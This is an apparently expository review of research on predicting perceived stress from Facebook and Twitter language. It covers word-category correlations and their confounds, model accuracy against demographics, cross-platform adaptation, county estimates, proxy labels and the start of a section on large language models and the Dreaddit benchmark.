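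### Negation, "I need" and lack of control

Guntuku and colleagues interpret "I need", "struggling with" and "tired of" as signs that people feel they lack resources or control. They suggest that negation also reflects a "lack of" things. This interpretation fits both the definition of stress and the PSS, which has items on control and coping. Someone who posts about losing control and then ticks "very often" on those items has reported the same feeling twice. The agreement is a good sign that posts and the questionnaire measure something similar, but it adds little to the understanding of stress on which the questionnaire was based.

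Negation is a much vaguer sign than "losing control", because "I can't keep up" and "I can't wait for Saturday" count equally, even though only the first expresses a lack of control.

Some supporting evidence comes from *Linguistic Analysis of Online Domestic Violence Testimonies in the Context of COVID-19*, a study of Reddit posts. People who had stayed in an abusive relationship used more negations than people who had left, by about 0.42 standard deviations. Those who stayed plausibly had less control over their lives. But the researchers had not predicted this result, and someone still in such a relationship has more current obstacles to describe, whatever their state of mind.

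There is little direct research on the language of control. *Semantic Agency Patterns Signal Depressive Experiences*, a study of postpartum communication on social media, looks at agency, roughly the sense of being able to act and bring things about. It reports finding only one earlier set of studies that tested agency as a marker of depression in language, and those looked only at whether people used the active or the passive voice.

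Informal style may also explain these correlations. "I", "not", "really" and "you know" are common in chatty writing and rare in announcements. Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, found that among 1,006 Twitter users, those with more depressive symptoms used more verbs and adverbs and fewer long words, which also looks more conversational. If people under stress use Facebook more for conversation, several word categories could rise together without any of them indicating that the person lacks something. The same objection applies to Guntuku and colleagues' suggestion that fillers such as "I mean" indicate low self-esteem.

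### Exhaustion and pain

Guntuku and colleagues say that exhaustion is typical of prolonged stress and that pain and sickness are known to correlate with it. No item on the PSS mentions tiredness or pain, so the exhaustion topic, unlike the one about losing control, doesn't just repeat the questionnaire's items.

Tiredness has many causes, and some of them also cause stress. A parent with a newborn, a nurse on night shifts and someone with a chronic illness may all post "so tired" and score high on the PSS. In these cases, the exhaustion may be causing the stress.

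Depression is another possibility, because it disturbs sleep and appetite. In *Head versus heart*, Liu, Ungar and colleagues (2022) collected about 3.4 million Facebook posts from 2,986 American adults who had answered questionnaires on loneliness and depression. Words about sickness, pain and sleep correlated with both, but they no longer correlated with loneliness when the researchers controlled for depression. Bodily complaints therefore seem to indicate depression more than loneliness. Nobody has reported the same check for stress.

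A later labelling of the "physical pain" topic gives further reason to doubt that it is about the body. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024), which Guntuku co-wrote, used the same 2,000 Facebook topics but labelled this one "despair". Rai and colleagues checked their labels by reading posts in which the topics were prominent. That leaves "feeling sick" as the main evidence that stressed people post about bodily symptoms, though "sick", "crap" and "ugh" may express disgust.

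### "We", friends and family

People with higher stress scores used "we" less and wrote less about friends, which Guntuku and colleagues take to mean that they portray themselves as isolated. The rival explanation is that they are more likely to live alone. Someone who lives with a partner writes "we had pancakes", while someone who lives alone writes "I had pancakes". Living alone can therefore affect the use of both "we" and "I", two of the strongest categories. Guntuku and colleagues mention no question about marriage or who shared participants' homes.

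Liu, Ungar and colleagues' results suggest that "we" is more specifically linked to loneliness than "I" is. Both words correlated with loneliness, "I" at .10 and "we" at −.12. After the researchers controlled for depression, the correlation for "I" was no longer significant, while the one for "we" was −.07. Affiliation words, family words, and topics containing "husband", "wife" and "wifey" also still correlated with loneliness, so the remaining correlations could partly reflect marriage. But living alone is also a common reason for being lonely, so a person's words can reflect both their marital status and their loneliness.

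An Australian trial gives further evidence that the use of "we" is linked to depression symptoms. In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* (2025), O'Dea, Batterham and colleagues studied 218 adults, most of whom had at least moderate symptoms of depression at the start. Over nine weeks, the participants supplied eight kinds of text, including private messages, diary entries, emotional essays and made-up social media posts. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks so that one would not systematically influence another. They then tested 113 LIWC features against symptom scores, correcting for the number of tests.

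Only three of the eight kinds of text produced any significant correlation, and no feature was significant in more than one kind. In the social media posts, use of "we" correlated with depressive symptoms at −.26. Participants wrote these posts on four occasions, and the separate correlations were all negative (−.17, −.17, −.14 and −.09), though none was significant after correction. When O'Dea and colleagues combined every kind of text, the correlation was −.25.

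The correlation for "I" was not significant in any task. This is weak evidence against I-talk, because with 218 people a correlation must reach about .13 to be significant, even without correcting for multiple tests. If the true correlation is .13, as Edwards and Holtzman's meta-analysis estimated, a study of this size would miss it about half the time. The researchers also recruited only people with symptoms, which narrows the differences between participants and usually weakens correlations.

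Other results for social words are less encouraging. In Tuck and colleagues' experiment, affiliation words did not correlate significantly with depressive symptoms in sad or happy stories. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* found that young people's use of "I" in counselling chats was associated with psychiatric symptoms, but their use of "we" was not. People who contact a counsellor mostly write about their own problems, so they may have used "we" too rarely for a link to show.

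### Stress or distress in general?

If the same words become more frequent with depression, anxiety and loneliness, they can't identify stress in particular. Tackman and colleagues tested whether I-talk is specific to depression by also measuring negative emotionality, a lasting tendency to feel many kinds of bad emotion. The correlation between depression and I-talk shrank substantially when they controlled for negative emotionality, but the correlation between negative emotionality and I-talk did not when they controlled for depression. They conclude that I-talk is better understood as a marker of proneness to distress than of depression.

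The PSS, which also asks about bad feelings, probably picks up the same tendency. Different measures can correlate with much of the same language. In Liu, Ungar and colleagues' data, 27 of the 31 LIWC categories that correlated with loneliness (87%) also correlated with depression.

How much of the correlation between I-talk and stress would survive a control for depression? The formula for a partial correlation needs three ordinary correlations:

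*r* after control = [*r*(I, stress) − *r*(I, depression) × *r*(stress, depression)] / √[(1 − *r*(I, depression)²) × (1 − *r*(stress, depression)²)]

The Facebook study found a correlation of .22 between I-talk and stress. For stress and depression, .70 is about midway between the two values that Cohen and colleagues found. If I-talk and depression correlate at .13, as Edwards and Holtzman found, controlling for depression lowers the correlation between I-talk and stress only to (.22 − .091) / .708, or about .18. But if I-talk and depression correlated at .25 among Guntuku and colleagues' participants, it would fall to about .07, too small to be significant with 601 people. Guntuku and colleagues report no depression scores, so either result is possible.

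Kelley and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict depression from Twitter users' language was specific to depression. The users filled in nine questionnaires, and the researchers compared the model's predictions with all nine scores for people whose data had not been used to train it. The predictions correlated at .16 with depression, .16 with social anxiety, .19 with schizotypy (unusual beliefs and perceptions) and .21 with generalised anxiety. The differences between these correlations are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the model had learned anything particular to depression. The predictions were not related to every problem, since their correlation with alcohol abuse was only .04.

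*Linguistic markers of emotional reactivity and their association with anxiety, depression, and stress* (Ta-Johnson, Swafford and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to stress because it measured stress directly. The researchers asked 106 emergency call takers and dispatchers at a large police department to describe a high-stress situation at work and to complete the DASS-21, the questionnaire that Settanni and Marengo used in Italy. They counted words that raters in earlier research had judged strongly negative. Use of these words correlated at .34 with anxiety and .31 with depression, but the correlation with stress was only .13 and not statistically significant.

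With so few people, a correlation of .13 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.06 to .31, so it doesn't contradict the correlations of .17 and .19 on Facebook. The difference between anxiety and stress is more informative. In this group, negative words correlated more strongly with anxiety than with stress. The two scores came from the same people and correlated with each other at .77, and a standard test for comparing such correlations gives a *p*-value of about .001.

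Ta-Johnson and colleagues point out that words like "shoot" and "blood" count as negative even when a dispatcher is only describing a call. These job-related words could distort all three correlations, but they don't readily explain why anxiety and stress differed. The study did not test I-talk because it did not count "I".

### Black and White Facebook users

All these correlations are averages, so the link may be missing in some groups. Rai and colleagues looked for a difference between Black and White users in a sample of 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. About three quarters were women. Participants shared their posts and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on depressive symptoms.

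Use of "I" rose with depression among White participants but not among Black participants. Black participants used "I" more overall than White participants, and their rates varied about as much, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the missing correlation. Five topics about negative feelings, including worthlessness, self-criticism and "despair", also rose with depression only among White participants.

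The researchers then trained one model on posts by White participants and another on posts by Black participants, and tested both on people whose posts they had held out:

| Model trained on | *r* with depression, White users | *r* with depression, Black users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White users' posts | .39 | .13 |
| Black users' posts | .20 | .13 |

Leaving one group out of the training data, the usual explanation for such a gap, doesn't explain this one. The model trained on Black users' posts did no better for Black users than the other model, and even did somewhat better for White users. The amount of text was similar too, with medians of about 14,300 words for White participants and 12,600 for Black participants. Earlier research also suggests that the PHQ-9 measures depression equally well in both groups.

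Rai and colleagues suggest that European Americans may think of the self as independent, while Black Americans combine this with a more social idea of the self, but they did not measure how participants thought of themselves. They also suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not examine, such as tone of voice.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects to the idea that depression in Black people doesn't show in language at all. He argues that public posts may be the wrong place to look. Many adults consider mental illness taboo, and Black people who also face discrimination have further reason to discuss it only in private settings. Text messages, therapy and ordinary conversation also provide more context than a short post. Rai and colleagues had also asked whether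 their result applied beyond social media.

De Freitas's argument could explain both the missing words for despair and the missing link between "I" and depression. People can hide an illness without avoiding the pronoun, but Tuck and colleagues found that "I" tracked symptoms only when people wrote about something sad. If Black users keep sad experiences off Facebook, their use of "I" there would have little connection with depression. De Freitas offers no data on this, and White users post in public too, so his explanation requires Black users to be more guarded than White users. Comparing private messages with public posts from the same people would test it.

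Neither paper measured stress. Guntuku and colleagues calculated their correlation for the word "I" across all participants, so it could average a stronger link in one group with no link in another.

### What people choose to post

People from different groups are guarded in public. In *Inspecting Vulnerability to Depression From Social Media Affect*, a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, 77 people reported a stressful life event in a survey, but only about 10% of them had mentioned it in a post. People with more depressive symptoms used more negative words but also more positive ones, and the study's authors suspect that they used the positive words to present themselves well. On Facebook, about 55% of status updates contain positive emotional language and 34% contain negative, according to figures cited in *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics*.

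People choose what to post partly based on what they want others to see. Someone who writes "I hate my job" may be under great stress or may enjoy complaining to friends. Someone else may write only about the garden because her manager follows her account. If people who complain online also complain more on questionnaires, their word scores and PSS scores could both be higher, producing a correlation even if they feel no more stressed than others.

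### Why the correlations don't show a cause

Most obviously, these correlations may arise because stress changes how people write, but writing can also change how people feel. O'Dea and colleagues' participants reported feeling more tired, more agitated and less content after writing essays about an important emotional issue. By contrast, Biester and colleagues hypothesised that telling other Reddit users about a depression diagnosis might itself be therapeutic. It is also possible that something else, such as debt or illness, causes both the stress and the posts about it.

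Random assignment is the usual way to separate these possibilities. Tuck and colleagues assigned the topic at random, so their experiment shows that writing about a sad event instead of a happy one increases the use of "I". They could not assign students to be depressed, so the correlation with symptoms in the same experiment is as open to rival explanations as any other correlation. O'Dea and colleagues randomised the order of the tasks, not the participants' symptoms, so their trial has the same limit.

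### Does one person's wording change with their stress?

Stress and word use can correlate across people even if nobody's wording changes when their stress does. Suppose Ana usually scores 12 on the PSS and uses "I" for 4% of her words, Ben scores 18 and uses it for 5%, and Carla scores 24 and uses it for 6%. Across the three, the use of "I" correlates perfectly with stress. Then each has a terrible month and scores six points higher, but uses "I" at the usual rate. The correlation is still perfect, but Ana's bad month can't be detected from how often she uses "I."

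Some evidence suggests that real people resemble Ana. Tackman and colleagues connect I-talk with negative emotionality, a lasting tendency. Guntuku and colleagues compared each person's single PSS score with posts written over a long period, so their method is better at finding differences between people than changes within one person. Liu, Ungar and colleagues note the same limitation in their own work and call for studies of change over time.

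A few studies have followed the same people over time, with mixed results. Tuck and colleagues cite research by Stamatis and others in which people whose depressive symptoms increased also used fewer words about social life in their text messages over the same period. This supports the interpretation that using fewer social words reflects isolation.

*Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury* gives less support to the idea that fewer social words reflect growing isolation. The study tracked people's language week by week around periods of suicidality. If the idea were right, social words should have declined beforehand, but affiliation words did not change significantly in the preceding weeks. They rose by about 0.4 percentage points in the week afterwards, perhaps because people sought or received support, and fell back two weeks later. "She" and "he" did become less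 common in the week before, which is some sign that people were paying less attention to others.

*Paint it Black* covers the longest record, the letters of Vincent van Gogh. It counted the pronouns in them, allowing for the recipient and the language he wrote in. The counts suggested that his self-focus gradually increased after he moved to Arles and met a series of misfortunes, with no such trend before. The authors say this cannot prove that he was clinically depressed. They also chose someone already known to have died by suicide, and self-focus may have risen in the same way in other people whose letters nobody has studied.

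None of these studies tracked perceived stress. O'Dea and colleagues came close to a suitable design by collecting symptom reports from participants every two weeks, but in the combined analysis they averaged each person's scores and compared people with one another. They recommend that future research look at how each person's language varies over time.

For stress, that would mean giving the same people the PSS every month and comparing each score with that month's posts. But a month of posts would contain too little text to measure small changes reliably. Someone who writes 500 words a month and has a steady 5% chance of using "I" for each word would usually use it for 3% to 7% of their words in any given month. A real rise of one percentage point would be too small to distinguish from that variation, so the researchers would need many months of posts from each person, or people who write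 a great deal.

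## How accurately can one person's stress be predicted from posts?

Each word category correlates only weakly with stress, but a model can combine dozens of categories or thousands of topics into one prediction. Guntuku and colleagues evaluated such models with their five-fold test, predicting each of the 601 participants' stress with a model trained on other people. They tried several kinds of regression and reported elastic net because it did marginally better, so the reported accuracy may be very slightly too high.

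### Results on held-out people

| Information given to the model | *r* with stress, Facebook | *r* with stress, Twitter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topics | .31 | .18 |
| LIWC categories | .29 | .22 |
| TensiStrength, a stress lexicon | .17 | .11 |
| Posting behaviour | .11 | .05 |
| Age, gender and race | .25 | .25 |
| Income and education | .23 | .23 |
| Language and demographics together | .33 | .26 |

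The demographic figures are the same in both columns because both describe the same people. Posting behaviour, which includes the number of posts, their length, and how many were made between midnight and six in the morning, is a very weak predictor of stress.

Facebook topics predicted stress best, with a correlation of .31. The model from the maternal mortality research, trained on 2,749 Facebook users, reached .32, so the figure seems fairly stable. I-talk alone correlated at .22, so thousands of extra measures only raised the shared variance from about 5% to about 10%. Some of that 10% probably comes from posts that mention stress or depression openly.

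Guntuku and colleagues call correlations of this size (here .31) high for measures of internal traits. They may be high compared with other results in psychology, where different ways of measuring a trait often agree poorly. But errors in the questionnaire explain little of why the correlation falls short of 1. If PSS scores correlate at .85 with a retest a week later, the highest correlation any predictor could be expected to reach is about .92, the square root of .85. Most of the gap between .31 and .92 must have other causes, and an obvious one is that people leave much of what stresses them out of their Facebook posts.

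### What language adds to age and income

A short form with questions about age, gender and race predicted stress almost as well as years of Facebook posts (.25 versus .31). The difference could be due to chance, because with 601 people each figure has a margin of error of about .07. The form predicted stress better than Twitter posts did.

Combining language with demographics gave a correlation of .33 on Facebook, or about 11% of the variance. Age, gender and race account for about 6% without any text, so language adds at most five percentage points. It probably adds less, because income and education also contribute. If those two were entirely unrelated to age, gender and race, all five together would reach a correlation of √(.25² + .23²), or about .34, which leaves nothing for language to add. They surely overlap, so language probably adds something, but we can't say how much because Guntuku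 and colleagues don't report a result for all five demographic variables without language.

Adding demographics to Facebook posts improves the prediction only slightly, raising the correlation from .31 to .33. Words like "homework" and "grandkids" indicate a person's age, and age is related to stress. A model that seems to detect stress from language may therefore be partly detecting age, gender or income.

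Kelley and colleagues concluded that their model could not make meaningful predictions about individual users' depression from a year of Twitter activity. They held out 30% of their 1,006 users for testing. Predictions from age, gender and LIWC scores together correlated at .22 with depression, compared with .20 when they scrambled the LIWC scores to remove any information in them.

### Using only the last month of posts

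The PSS asks about the past month, while the posts covered a much longer period. When Guntuku and colleagues used only the posts from that month, *r* fell by about .02, which was not statistically significant.

This may be because people write in much the same way from month to month, so a sample from any month would do, or because recent posts are more informative about recent stress, which made up for having less text. Guntuku and colleagues don't report how many words were left, or whether everyone had posted that month. In Kelley and colleagues' Twitter data, the amount of text did matter. The model accounted for 1.0% of the variance in depression when the minimum was 43 words per user and 3.4% when it was 500, though the figure rose and fell in between.

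The one-month result is encouraging for estimating stress from recent posts. But the test still compared different people at a single time, so it doesn't show that a model could follow one person's stress from month to month.

### A lexicon of stressful words

TensiStrength scored .17 even though it is the only tool in the table built to detect stress. The program, described in Thelwall (2016), has one list of stress words and another of relaxation words, with each word rated from 1 to 5 for strength. It gives a sentence the score of its strongest stress word, and a longer text the score of its most stressful sentence. It also has rules for some problems that LIWC doesn't handle. Negating a relaxing word turns it into a stressful one, negating a stressful word cancels it, and exclamation marks or repeated letters ("woooorrried") raise the score.

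The list includes causes of stress as well as feelings, particularly for travel, because Thelwall was working on traffic information systems. "Almost home and the train is delayed" gets 3 out of 5 for stress because of the word "delayed". On the appraisal account, though, a delayed train is only an event and may not stress the writer.

Thelwall tested the program on 3,066 tweets that three people had rated for stress. Its scores correlated with their ratings at .44, while the raters' scores correlated with one another at .62 to .68, so the program did worse than a trained person but much better than chance. The correlation was lowest, at .33, for tweets he had collected by searching for insults. It was .38 for tweets with words about stress and relaxation, and .51 for tweets he had found by searching for common short words.

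Predicting how stressed a tweet sounds is a different task from predicting how stressed its writer feels. The two correlations, .44 and .17, aren't strictly comparable, because Thelwall scored single tweets and Guntuku and colleagues averaged the scores of all a person's posts. Averaging may have lowered the lexicon's correlation, since one very stressed message among two hundred ordinary ones hardly changes the mean. The lexicon also had fixed weights, while the LIWC and topic models could learn theirs from PSS scores. Even so, the drop is a reason for caution about tools that have only been compared with readers' judgements.

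The same people didn't sound equally stressed everywhere, either. Their average TensiStrength scores on Facebook and Twitter correlated at only .28.

### Picking out 200 people from 1,000

What does a correlation of .31 mean in practice? Suppose a university has the posts of 1,000 students and wants to find the 200 most stressed. It ranks them by predicted stress and flags the top 200. If predicted and actual stress both follow bell curves, the expected result is roughly this:

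| | Among the 200 most stressed | Not among them | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 67 | 133 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 133 | 667 | 800 |

Of the 200 students the model flags, 67 would be among the most stressed, compared with 40 if the 200 were chosen at random. The model still misses two thirds of the most stressed group. Most of the students it flags, about two thirds, aren't in that group, and about 65 of the 200 would have below-average stress.

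By the same calculation, the posts add little. With only age, gender and race (*r* = .25), which a three-question form could collect, the university would find about 61 of the 200. Analysing the language in everyone's Facebook history as well (*r* = .33) would raise that to about 69, or around eight more students.

Estimates of a single student's score are similarly imprecise. In the national norms, PSS scores have a mean of 15.8 and a standard deviation of 7.5. If a student's predicted stress is one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of their real score is about 18, but 95% of such students would score anywhere from about 4 to 32, which is most of the scale. Guessing the average for every student gives a typical error of 7.5 points, and using their posts reduces it to about 7.1.

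Predictions are less accurate for rarer cases. If the university flagged 50 students to find the 50 most stressed, it would find about seven of them, nearly three times as many as by chance. The other 43 or so students would be flagged by mistake.

Overall accuracy can be misleading here. In the table, the model classifies 734 of the 1,000 students correctly, or 73%, while a program that flagged nobody would classify 800 correctly.

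The model is more useful when mistakes have minor consequences and nobody acts on a single prediction. If the university can invite only 200 students to a free course on coping with stress, inviting the flagged ones would reach 67 of the most stressed instead of 40, and an unnecessary invitation does little harm. The flagged students would also score about three points higher on the PSS, on average, than the whole thousand, so the model can distinguish groups even though it is often wrong about their members. If the students are willing to answer ten questions, though, the university could give them the PSS instead.

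### Moving the model to Twitter

These numbers assume that the model is used on people like those it was trained on, writing in the same place. Guntuku and colleagues tested what happens when only the place changes. They trained models on Facebook posts and used them to predict stress from the same participants' tweets:

| Training | LIWC, tested on Twitter | Topics, tested on Twitter |
| --- | --- | --- |
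| Twitter posts | .22 | .18 |
| Facebook posts | .23 | .15 |
| Facebook and Twitter posts | .24 | .17 |
| Facebook posts, adapted with EasyAdapt | .23 | .16 |
| Facebook posts, adapted with Transfer Component Analysis | .27 | .18 |

The accuracy of predictions from topics fell by half, from .31 on Facebook to .15 on Twitter. Most of the fall seems to come from stress being harder to detect on Twitter, since even a topic model trained on tweets only reached .18. Guntuku and colleagues suggest that topics don't carry over well between platforms, whereas a dictionary such as LIWC is more stable. This is plausible, since other researchers had derived the topics from Facebook statuses, but moving the model accounts for only the remaining .03.

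The LIWC model trained on Facebook posts predicted stress about as well on tweets (.23) as the one trained on tweets (.22), although both did worse than LIWC did on Facebook (.29).

Stress is harder to predict from Twitter than from Facebook, even though the participants wrote about the same amount on both. They averaged 1,649 tweets of 17 words, or about 28,000 words each, but the content differed from their Facebook posts. On Twitter, the LIWC category most strongly correlated with stress was comparisons, such as "greater" and "best", with a correlation of .16. Guntuku and colleagues think that I-talk (using words such as "I" and "my") was less useful there because Twitter users tend to leave out the pronoun, writing "so tired" where they might write "I'm so tired" on Facebook.

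Domain adaptation is the general name for methods that adjust a model trained in one setting so that it works in another. EasyAdapt does this by giving the model three copies of every word score. One copy is shared between the platforms, one is for Facebook only and one is for Twitter only:

Facebook user: (*x*, *x*, 0)  
Twitter user: (*x*, 0, *x*)

The model learns a weight for each copy. Suppose someone uses "I" for 5% of their words on Facebook and 3% on Twitter, and the weights are 1 for the shared copy, 0.2 for Facebook and 1 for Twitter. Their use of "I" adds 5 × (1 + 0.2) = 6 to the prediction from Facebook and 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the prediction from Twitter, because each "I" counts for more on Twitter. The model needs stress scores for users of both platforms to learn these weights.

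Transfer Component Analysis needs no stress scores from Twitter. It searches for combinations of word scores that are distributed similarly on Facebook and Twitter, and the researcher then trains the model on them. Some word categories might vary a lot on Twitter only because certain users post mostly news headlines. A model trained on Facebook would predict different stress levels from this variation, even though it doesn't reflect stress. Matching the distributions reduces this error.

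With this method, the result for LIWC rose from .23 to .27. Some of the gain may be luck, since the margin of error is larger than the gain and it's a little surprising that the method with less information did better than EasyAdapt.

This test was also easy in one respect, because the people were the same on both platforms and had answered the same questionnaire. The model could be less accurate for a different population, such as teenagers or users in another country. Even on one platform, the depression models worked poorly for Black users.

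### Predicting stress in counties

Guntuku and colleagues wanted a model that worked on Twitter so that they could estimate stress for whole US counties. Surveying every county is expensive, but public tweets are easy to collect. They used a 10% sample of tweets from 2009 to 2015 and could place about a fifth of these in a county, using coordinates or the location in the user's profile. After dropping counties with fewer than 100,000 words, they had 2,710 counties, averaging 8.9 million words each. They applied the adapted LIWC model to each county's average word use and compared the results with stress reported in Gallup's telephone surveys.

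With adaptation, the correlation was .34. The best model without adaptation reached .26, and a model using each county's age, gender, income and education reached .24. The demographic model left out race, which had been one of the predictors for individuals, so it may have been at an unfair disadvantage.

Song lyrics or sarcasm can distort a prediction about one person, but a county model averages them out over nine million words. Still, the model's correlation of .34 with Gallup's measure of stress accounts for only about 12% of the variation between counties, and it isn't clear that the model is picking up stress in particular. Its scores correlated more strongly with physical inactivity (.44) and the rate of primary care doctors (−.43). The correlation with poor mental health days was just .14, though we would expect it to be among the highest if the scores mainly reflected stress. The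 scores may reflect something broader about deprived or rural places. Socioeconomic differences don't fully explain the pattern, because the correlation with inactivity was still .31 after Guntuku and colleagues controlled for them.

A county's score is a poor basis for judging how stressed one resident is. If one county averages 17 on the PSS and another averages 15, with the usual standard deviation of 7.5 in both, a random resident of the first will score higher than a random resident of the second only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This also assumes that we know the real averages, which the tweets only estimate roughly.

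The people who tweet may not be the ones who are stressed. In a county where a factory has closed, nurses might post about exhaustion while the workers who lost their jobs post nothing. The county's tweets could express a lot of stress, and its average stress could be high, even if the nurses were coping well. Inferring something about individuals from a correlation between places is called the ecological fallacy. More tweets or a stronger county-level correlation would not fix it.

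### Training on signs instead of questionnaires

A model with an *r* of .31 could sort people into above-average and below-average stress with about 60% accuracy. Many published models have much better reported results. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, note reported accuracies of 80% to 90% for conditions such as depression and schizophrenia.

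Part of the difference comes from what the models predict. Questionnaires and clinical interviews take time and need people's cooperation, so researchers often use proxy labels. They count someone as having a condition if the person follows a support organisation, posts in a forum about the condition, or writes "I was diagnosed with" it. This can provide thousands of examples with little effort, but the model learns to recognise people who do these things, and they may differ from people who have the condition.

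Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, compared models trained on different kinds of evidence that a person had schizophrenia. They trained one model on 861 Twitter users who followed a schizophrenia support organisation, another on 412 who said they had a diagnosis, and a third on 153 whose statements of diagnosis two psychiatrists had judged genuine. These three models learned to distinguish such users from similar Twitter users who showed no such sign. A fourth model learned from patients with a clinical diagnosis and healthy volunteers, most of whom shared their Facebook archives. They then tested all four models on 20 other patients and 9 other healthy volunteers.

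Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Label used in training | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on patients and volunteers | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
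| Follows a support organisation | .95 | .20 | 2 | 5 |
| States a diagnosis | .80 | .38 | 12 | 7 |
| States a diagnosis, judged genuine by psychiatrists | .85 | .51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | .76 | .82 | 14 | 1 |

The model that scored best on its own data did worst on patients. It flagged only two of the 20 patients and more than half of the healthy people, so reversing its predictions would have been more accurate. The third model flagged 15 patients but also eight of the nine healthy people, so it could not distinguish the two groups.

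Ernala and colleagues looked at the words behind these errors. For the first model, the strongest signs of schizophrenia included "mental health", "illness" and "stigma". Followers of a support organisation use such words, as do carers, campaigners and professionals, but the patients rarely did. One healthy volunteer was flagged after joking about being mentally ill for using a phone in day mode. The third model classified one patient, who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies, as healthy.

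With 29 people in the test, the exact figures are unreliable. The true value behind the .51 could plausibly be anywhere from about .3 to .7. The .20 and the .82 are both too far from .5 to be easily explained by chance.

A more serious problem is that the platform changed along with the labels. The three proxy models learned from public tweets, while 99% of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook. The fourth model was trained and tested on the same mix of platforms. Ernala and colleagues did a coarse check that the two platforms' vocabularies were similar overall, but the stress results show that a model can lose accuracy on a new platform even when the people are the same. Part of the fall from .95 to .20 may therefore come from the change of platform.

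Kelley and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing the definition of depression while keeping the same people and platform. A model was 83.6% accurate when they defined depression by whether someone's tweets contained keywords about it, and 57% accurate when they defined it by a questionnaire. The first result is partly circular, since the researchers used the tweets both to label people as depressed and to predict those labels. Only about half of the people who used the keywords scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for depression.

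Neither comparison involved stress, but proxy labels for stress have the same weakness. Labeling people as stressed because they post in a stress forum misses the many stressed people who never choose to talk about it, and includes some people who are there to give advice. Guntuku and colleagues avoided this problem by using the PSS, which made their test more relevant but also harder, and this partly explains their lower scores.

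### What reviews have found about labels

Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed 75 studies published between 2013 and 2018, seven of which predicted stress, and found that proxy labels were common. In 25 studies, researchers inferred a condition from the communities people belonged to or the accounts they followed. In 17 they relied on people's statements about themselves, and in only 14 they gave participants a screening questionnaire. Some studies used more than one method. In 33 of the 75, researchers accepted their initial labels without checking them.

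The review also checked for five details needed to repeat a study: the number of examples, the number of features, the algorithm, the validation method and the performance. Only 32 of the 75 papers gave all five, and most of the others left out the number of features. De Choudhury worked on both the review and the schizophrenia study, so their criticisms aren't entirely independent.

Owen, Lynham and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, reviewed research up to February 2024 and still found a shortage of good data. They call for larger datasets that record exactly when each person was diagnosed, because without a date researchers can't tell whether the posts come from before the illness, during it or after treatment. They also think the methods need more development before health services consider using them, and that combining text with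 voice, images and video is more promising than using text alone.

Researchers still use proxy labels for stress. *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026), which estimates how news affects people's well-being, measures stress with a classifier trained to distinguish posts in Reddit's r/stress forum from posts unrelated to mental health.

A high score from this classifier means that a text resembles what people write in that forum. The score may be only weakly related to how the writer would answer the PSS.

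A model can also score high on its own test data while making mistakes that are obvious to a human reader. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) describes a classifier for symptoms of depression that scored about .9 out of 1 on test data similar to its training data. But on ordinary tweets, it labelled sports banter as symptoms with high confidence. Its training data contained only sentences about symptoms, so it had not been trained to recognise sentences without them.

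People and programs can disagree about what counts as a sign of poor mental health. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) compared a language model's labels with human labels for posts about mental health. Their agreement was .22, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper warns against using models' scores on these labels to measure how well the models detect what a human would call a personal disclosure.

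*Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) recommends removing words such as "depressed" and "anxious" from the text to see whether a model still works, then testing it on a different kind of data. It notes that few researchers do both. For researchers who can't avoid proxy labels, Shani and Stade suggest comparing the labels with an established clinical measure in at least some of the participants. For stress, a researcher could ask a few hundred of the people who wrote the posts to fill in the PSS.

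## Do large language models infer stress better than word counts do?

Guntuku and colleagues needed questionnaire scores from hundreds of people to train a model that predicts stress from word counts. A large language model doesn't need such a training set because its developers have already trained it on huge amounts of text. A user can paste in someone's posts and ask it to score the writer's stress. Researchers call this use zero-shot because the model gets no labelled examples of the task. Anyone who can see the posts can therefore ask for a psychological profile of the person who wrote them.

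A language model can also account for negation and irony, which LIWC misses. Whether this makes its estimates more accurate depends on what it is estimating.

### Stressed posts and stressed people

"Detecting stress" can mean three tasks. Suppose Maria posts "Three deadlines and no sleep, I can't do this." The first task is to judge whether the post sounds stressed, and most readers would say it does. The second is to estimate Maria's score on the PSS, which covers her whole month. She may have had one bad evening in a good month, while another user under great stress may post mostly about her garden. The third is to recognise an explicit disclosure, such as "my doctor says I'm burnt out", where the information is already in the text.

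A system can do well on one task and badly on another. TensiStrength, the stress lexicon, matched readers' ratings of tweets far better than it matched Facebook users' PSS scores. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* found poor agreement between a language model and human labellers even on recognising disclosures, which sounds like the easiest task.

### Judging passages from Reddit

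The usual benchmark for inferring stress from posts is Dreaddit, a set of passages from Reddit. Turcan and McKeown (2019) collected 187,444 posts from ten forums about abuse, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, money problems and relationships. They cut some of the posts into five-sentence passages and had at least five crowd workers label each one. The workers judged whether the writer was expressing stress and felt negatively about it, not whether the situation seemed stressful, and the majority vote became the label. The final dataset has 3,553 passages, 52.3% of them labeled "stress".

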